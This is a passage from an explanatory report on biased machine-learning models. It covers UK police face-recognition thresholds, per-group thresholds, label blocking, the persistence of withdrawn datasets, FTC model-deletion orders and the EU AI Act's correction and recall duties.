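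The laboratory measured unequal errors but did not examine Cognitec's training data or trace the errors to that data. Under-representation is a plausible cause, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also lists outside factors that are harder to control. It notes that commercial developers generally do not publish details of their training sets. The case is therefore good evidence about what customers can do with a biased model, but it does not prove that a biased dataset caused the unequal errors.

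### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

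With the higher threshold, the police lost the results of three-quarters of the searches that had produced a possible match. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The police may have lost more because security camera images are often blurred or taken at awkward angles, which can lower the scores of correct matches too. But without knowing how many of the lost results were correct, nobody can tell how many investigations the higher threshold would have harmed.

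In a statement reported by DESIblitz, the police lead for the database defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from dangerous people. The police also reissued training and guidance, and said they were confident that existing safeguards would protect people from the bias.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. It seems to have been fairly low, judging by two figures. In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that the software, at its operational setting, found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a seller of face-comparison software, reports that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at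 least one possible match, and attributes the figure to the police inspectorate. That is much closer to the original 56% than to 14%, although the two counts may not cover the same systems.

The Home Office published the test results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, criticised the police for using the software without adequate safeguards. It added that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

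The ICO was still discussing the bias with the Home Office in March 2026, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It also wanted every force to test routinely for discriminatory results. A force could then measure what it gained and lost by changing the threshold, which would at least make the change easier to judge.

### A different threshold for each group

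If a single threshold is too crude, a customer can set a separate one for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes how to do this. The method needs the model's scores and a test set with correct answers and group labels, but not the weights or the original training data.

Applied to the laboratory's figures, with the aim of keeping false matches below 0.5% in every group, it could give these settings:

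| Person in the picture | Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.90 | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Asian women | 0.85 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| White men | 0.80 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

This reduces missed matches from 17.0% to 1.1% among Black men and from 9.5% to 1.2% among white men, compared with a threshold of 0.90 for everyone. Black women gain nothing, although a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 might suit them better. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same searches used to choose the thresholds.

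Separate thresholds can equalise either false positives or missed cases, but not always both. Suppose that, with a false positive rate of 10%, a disease classifier detects 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B. If no threshold does better for group B, the only way to equalise both rates is to make the results worse for group A. Hardt and colleagues allow for random decisions in such cases. Here, the customer could ignore the score for a random quarter of group A and answer "yes" for 10% of them. The detection rate in group A would then be

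0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

and its false positive rate would stay at 10%. This is levelling down, because group B gains nothing. Hardt and colleagues argue that it gives the organisation using the model a reason to improve it for group B. A customer who cannot change the model can respond to that incentive only by pressing the supplier or buying a better product.

To apply group thresholds, the customer must also know each person's group. A clinic may have this in its records, but police searching for an unknown person would have to guess it from the picture. If they guessed wrong, they would apply the wrong threshold.

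Using different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores in employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids treating someone less favourably because of race or sex, even with good intentions. With the thresholds above, a score of 0.82 would make a white man a possible match but not a Black woman, and he could argue that this was discrimination. A single threshold is also legally risky, because the Equality Act restricts practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage unless the organisation can justify them. A customer would therefore need legal advice before adopting group thresholds, even if they reduced errors for nearly everyone.

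### Sending results to people

A customer can accept high scores automatically, reject low ones and send those in between to a person. This catches only errors with intermediate scores. The high-scoring false alarms that a hospital token can cause, for example, would never reach a doctor. Also checking a random sample of the high and low scores would help reveal such mistakes.

British police are supposed to check every face match. A trained operator compares the photographs, then an investigating officer reviews the match and must look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show how many false matches these checks would remove.

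Even effective checks may leave the errors unequal. If reviewers rejected 90% of false matches in every group, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women. Far fewer people would be harmed, but the ratio between the two groups' rates would stay the same.

The checks may also be less effective than this. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition software is often more accurate than people and that its errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where a human reviewer may also be fooled. By March 2026, it had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a search with a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face. They had no corroborating evidence, and Gatlin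 spent 17 months in jail.

In Britain, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using the software, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in *The Guardian*, some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence. Some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases investigators took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

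These findings undermine the argument for restoring the lower threshold, because the police had relied on human checks to contain the bias. The extent of the harm is unclear. Police documents from November 2025 record no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Campaigners and CaraComp also point to missing search records. Without a record, a person who became a suspect through a false match might never find out.

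### Blocking an answer

A customer can filter out a particular offensive or dangerous answer before anyone sees it. The best-known example comes from Google, which did control its own model. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label.

Tom Simonite of *Wired* tested Google Photos in 2018 with tens of thousands of pictures, many of them showing animals. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. In May 2023 Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* repeated the test with 44 pictures. Google Photos found other animals but not the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. Google told the reporters that the benefit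 of these labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

That appears to be the latest well-documented test of the block. Google has since added a search feature based on its Gemini models, so the result may not hold for the current product.

Two former employees told Grant and Hill that Google had included too few photographs of Black people in the training data. If so, blocking the label did not correct the under-representation that led to the mistake. The network could still have confused the same faces and animals internally, and worse recognition of Black people could have affected labels that remained in use. The block did reliably prevent one serious insult from recurring, with little inconvenience to most users. The same method would be useless for a pneumonia classifier, because "pneumonia" is the only finding the model reports.

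### Replacing the model

Sometimes a newer version of the same product is enough. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the version used by British police, 5.5, to 2020. Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time of the test results, and told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 version to 0.5% in a 2024 version. Neither was the version the police used, so these figures show only that the supplier had made progress, but an upgrade was an obvious option to test.

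The Home Office instead chose an algorithm from another company, Idemia, in an open competition. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and searches. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 (Idemia uses a different scoring scale), the software found everyone who was in the database and produced no false matches.

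Outside that range, gaps reappeared:

| Threshold | What the laboratory measured | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | False matches by age | 2.8% for ages 42 to 76, 8.2% for ages 21 to 29 |
| 7727 | Correct matches by ethnic group | 92.5% for Black people, 97.4% for Asian people |
| 7727 | Correct matches among Black people | 90.2% for women, 95.3% for men |

This is a major improvement, because Cognitec's software still made at least one of the two kinds of error at every threshold in the published results. But the photographs were mostly clear, and the test included only 60 Black women. If none of 60 people has a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias", a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

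The new software's fairness will also depend on its threshold. The Home Office promised in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and to monitor the system in use. But the police may still change the settings as a matter of operational policy. If clear matches in poor-quality images score too low, the police could face the same pressure to lower the threshold as in 2024.

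The replacement was not yet in use for national searches on 4 November 2026, 26 months after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Home Office had expected it to be operational in 2026, but announced that day that forces could begin to adopt it "from next year". Until they do, a higher threshold and better human checks are the main protections for people whose photographs are in the database.

On the same day, the government announced plans for a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race in technologies used by the police. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it from using a system. The watchdog would combine and expand the work of existing regulators, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed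 the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The answers will depend on a police reform bill that the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November.

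## Can a flawed dataset or model be recalled?

A supplier that repairs a biased model still has to reach the copies already in use. A carmaker can recall a faulty part because it knows which cars contain it and can usually find their owners. Few developers of datasets or models keep comparable records. In the best-studied cases, people kept using copies of a dataset, and networks trained on it, after its creators withdrew it.

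### What outlived three face datasets

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied three collections of pictures of people. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, DukeMTMC held video recorded on Duke University's campus, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was an early set of faces photographed outside the laboratory. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in 2019, after critics objected to how the pictures had been collected and how others were using them.

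There was no list of users, so the researchers first looked for derivatives (altered copies, added annotations and pretrained models), then used an academic search engine to find papers that cited a dataset or one of its derivatives. Many papers cite a dataset without using it, so the researchers read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data. Of the 276 sampled papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative, 179 had used one of them.

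| What remained after withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available from two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets containing original pictures | 5 | 2 |
| Pretrained models | In 20 public code repositories | None found |
| Uses in 2020, in a sample of about a fifth of the papers | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the last row gives an estimate of about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search missed some derivatives and covered only published research. But nobody knows how many papers would have used the data without the withdrawals, so the figures don't show how much use the withdrawals prevented.

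Copies of MS-Celeb-1M lasted much longer than that. Google Dataset Search lists a cleaned version on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, that was last updated in December 2024. Cleaning removes mislabelled or badly aligned pictures. As Peng and colleagues point out, it could also remove more pictures of one demographic group than another, so a derived dataset may have a different bias from the original.

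LFW's creators never withdrew the dataset, but in 2019 they added a disclaimer that it lacked diversity and that nobody should use it to judge whether an algorithm was fit for commercial use. By then companies were already using it that way. Commercial systems accounted for 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The disclaimer had no legal force, and Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems that were still being advertised with their LFW scores.

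### Tiny Images and its descendants

Tiny Images, a collection of nearly 80 million very small pictures from the web, is a clearer case of a dataset withdrawn because of its contents. Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020) drew attention to its offensive labels and the lack of consent from the people pictured. MIT took the collection down and asked users to delete their copies. Hundreds of peer-reviewed papers had already used it, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

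Researchers still routinely use CIFAR-10, a subset of Tiny Images that appears in many of the experiments on transferring and removing bias. CIFAR-10 didn't necessarily inherit the offensive labels, because its makers had people sort the pictures into ten new classes, such as cats and trucks. The withdrawal of a dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether datasets derived from it are safe, and someone has to check whether the particular fault passed on to them.

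Removing a dataset completely can also make it harder to audit networks that were trained on it and are still in service. Auditors may need the original pictures to count how often each group appears or to look for shortcuts. It might be better to stop general downloads but keep a copy that approved researchers can inspect.

### Why a withdrawal doesn't reach the copies

The most basic reason a dataset is hard to recall is that nobody records who downloaded it. Its creator can change the web page, but someone who saved the files three years ago has no reason to visit it again. Even someone who did might not learn much. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website then contained only filler text.

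Licences usually govern what people may do with their copy of a dataset or model, without obliging them to check for corrections. People may also ignore the restrictions. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, yet Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories that offered models trained on it under licences permitting commercial use. The licence disappeared when Microsoft took down the dataset's website, so later users of a copy could not easily find the restrictions.

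It is also unclear whether a licence for pictures covers a network trained on them. PyTorch and Keras, two widely used programming tools, come with networks trained on ImageNet. Their representatives suggested in online discussions that commercial use of these networks was generally acceptable, but would not give an official answer.

The last obstacle is that it is often hard to trace which dataset a paper or model used. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other means of access. In 42 of 446 cases, the researchers could not work out which dataset a paper referred to. Model documentation has similar gaps. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) gives the example of a summarisation model whose card names a set of Telugu news articles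 but doesn't say where to find it. Another model's card has no information about training data.

These gaps compound along a chain of adapted models. If each developer has an 80% chance of recording the parent model correctly, the chance of tracing a fifth-generation model back to its origin is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Flawed medical data in 2026

Recent cases suggest that little has improved. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular Kaggle datasets of patient records, on stroke and diabetes. Nobody could establish where the data came from. The datasets met none of nine criteria for documenting a dataset's origin, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson works.

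The researchers found 124 papers that had built models on the two datasets. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, three of the models had probably reached clinical practice, and another 11 had become tools with a user interface. Two of those tools, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Journals have retracted seven of the papers, but retracting a paper doesn't take any tool based on it offline.

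In a related case, Kaggle did withdraw a collection of faces that researchers had used to train networks to detect stroke. The collection included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis. The statistician Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, told Kaggle that the data were "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle did not remove them. Barnett then traced four of the pictures to a dental journal, which complained about copyright, and Kaggle had removed the collection by July 2026.

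Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that users now see an error page with no explanation. Kaggle notifies the person who uploaded a removed dataset, but it did not answer a question about how it informs the dataset's users. At least two papers published in 2026 used the stroke dataset.

The tabular stroke dataset is still available. A July 2026 preprint defended using it on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so. The preprint's figure came from the work in which Barnett and colleagues had warned against using the dataset.

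### What a warning would need

A useful warning has to identify the affected data exactly, explain the fault and reach people who already have a copy. This would require several linked records:

| Record | What it would have to contain |
|---|---|
| Dataset page | A permanent identifier, the licence, and any withdrawal notice with its date and reason, kept online after the data are gone |
| Datasheet | The source of the data, the number of examples in each group, known faults, unsuitable uses and a contact |
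| Model card | The identifier and version of every training dataset and of the parent model |
| Version record | What changed, which faults the change corrects, and which older versions people should stop using |
| User register | Who has each version, and how to reach them |

*Datasheets for Datasets (2018)* proposed many of the entries in the second row. Its questions also include whether any repository lists the papers or systems that use the dataset. LFW's creators could point to their results page, but that page lists people who reported a score, not companies that trained a product on the pictures without disclosing it.

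Version numbers matter even for small changes. Researchers used the Iris dataset, a set of flower measurements, for years before discovering that several versions with different measurements were circulating. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that a repository assign a new version number whenever a file changes.

Hugging Face already records some of the necessary links between parent and child models and supplies them through its programming interface. Laufer and colleagues used these links to map the platform's model family trees, and the platform could use them to warn the owners of every recorded descendant of a flawed model. It could not reach a company that had downloaded a model and kept its own version private, so the register in the last row would still be necessary.

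The warning also has to stay attached to the data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a collection of EU legal texts and found that 1,989 of 2,082 official corrections (95.5%) were missing. When language models saw the wrong and corrected versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version was dated and the correction was labelled as such, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. This is good evidence that publishing a correction separately from the data achieves little, although errors in text are a different problem from bias in images, and the study did not show that the models had learned their mistakes from that collection.

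### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can require a company to delete a model instead of relying on users to stop using it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several cases. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement because the company gives up what it gained from misusing data.

**Everalbum (2021).** Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company deceived users about its face recognition feature and kept their photos after they deactivated their accounts. According to the JOLT Digest, Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, first as Ever AI and later as Paravision.

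The settlement required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2021). The words "in part" would cover a network that had learned mostly from other pictures. The World Privacy Forum notes that the order also covered face embeddings, so deleting the photographs alone was not enough. The FTC announced the proposed settlement in January 2021. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the agency later promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade secrets removed.

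However, such an order binds the company it names, so an independent business that had already installed the software would not have to delete its copy merely because Everalbum had agreed to delete its own.

**Rite Aid (2023).** The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain lacked reasonable safeguards when it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid had not properly tested the system's accuracy and had used poor-quality pictures.

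The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the photographs and videos collected for the system, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024). Rite Aid had to tell third parties to delete such material too, so the order reached further along the supply chain than Everalbum's. But a supplier's general face-matching network, trained on other people's pictures, would not be derived from Rite Aid's photographs, so the supplier could keep selling it, along with any bias it had, to other shops.

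**OkCupid and Clarifai (2026).** In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photographs to Clarifai, an AI company, which trained face recognition models on them. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy promises, and settled with the site in March 2026. The order forbids OkCupid to misrepresent how it handles personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), and imposes no financial penalty.

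Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs and has also confirmed deleting the models, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Some Democrats thought the settlement was too weak, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The deletion came 12 years after the transfer, so others had plenty of time to reuse the results.

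In the Everalbum and OkCupid cases, the legal fault was how a company had obtained or shared the photographs. The models would have had to be deleted even if they had been fair. A regulator may have no such reason to order deletion when a company lawfully collects a badly skewed dataset. Kaggle likewise removed the stroke pictures over copyright, after a complaint about quality had failed.

### The EU's duties to correct and recall

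The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses faulty data and models more directly. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI used as a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

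The Act calls the company that markets a system its provider and the organisation that uses it a deployer. For a high-risk system, the main duties are these:

- **Data quality.** Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must look for biases likely to harm people and take steps to prevent or reduce them.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The provider must collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents.
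- **Corrective action.** A provider with reason to think that a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply. A recall means getting the system back from deployers, or taking it out of service.
- **Supply chain.** A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider and takes on these duties.

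Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those on data quality, corrective action and supply chains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

The articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone that chapter. But they cover high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems, so the articles probably have little practical effect on a biased classifier until those rules apply. National authorities can already order the withdrawal or recall of dangerous systems that break the Act, but they can't enforce its data requirements until those take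 effect. Other laws already apply. Makers of medical devices, for example, must monitor their products and correct unsafe ones.

The postponement also has a lasting effect. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided that it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new private customers in 2031 with its original, unexamined training data. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

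A significant change to the design brings the full set of duties into force, and the amendment does not specify whether retraining on corrected data counts as one. A company might therefore leave a known bias uncorrected to avoid the cost of compliance.

### Who has to pass on a known bias?

The amendment does strengthen the original provider's duties when another company becomes the provider of a modified system. The original provider must supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". These would presumably include a background shortcut that the original provider had discovered. A provider that breaches this duty can be fined.

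There are two large exceptions. The original provider owes nothing under this rule if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and components must normally agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system, but this does not apply to components released to the public under a free, open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. This second exception would probably cover an ordinary pretrained image network downloaded free of charge, and such networks are one of the most common ways for a bias to reach a new product.

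Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have had separate duties to give documentation to developers who build on their models and to publish a summary of their training data. These duties would not help someone who had built on a bird classifier or a face-matching network.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of group labels that record sensitive facts such as ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment's new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a applies now, unlike the duties for high-risk systems.

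The use must be "strictly necessary", a standard that lawmakers restored after the European Commission proposed a looser one, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The developer must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit access to the data it uses, record why it needed them, and not share them with other parties. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

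Article 4a helps hospitals that have bought a diagnostic system, because it can now give them a clear legal basis for comparing error rates between ethnic groups. It does not require them to make the comparison, though another law might.

Two of the conditions can also make audits difficult. Repeat audits need group labels, which the hospital may have had to delete after the first repair. The ban on access by other parties could stop the hospital from sharing its test set with the supplier, which is often the only company able to retrain the model.
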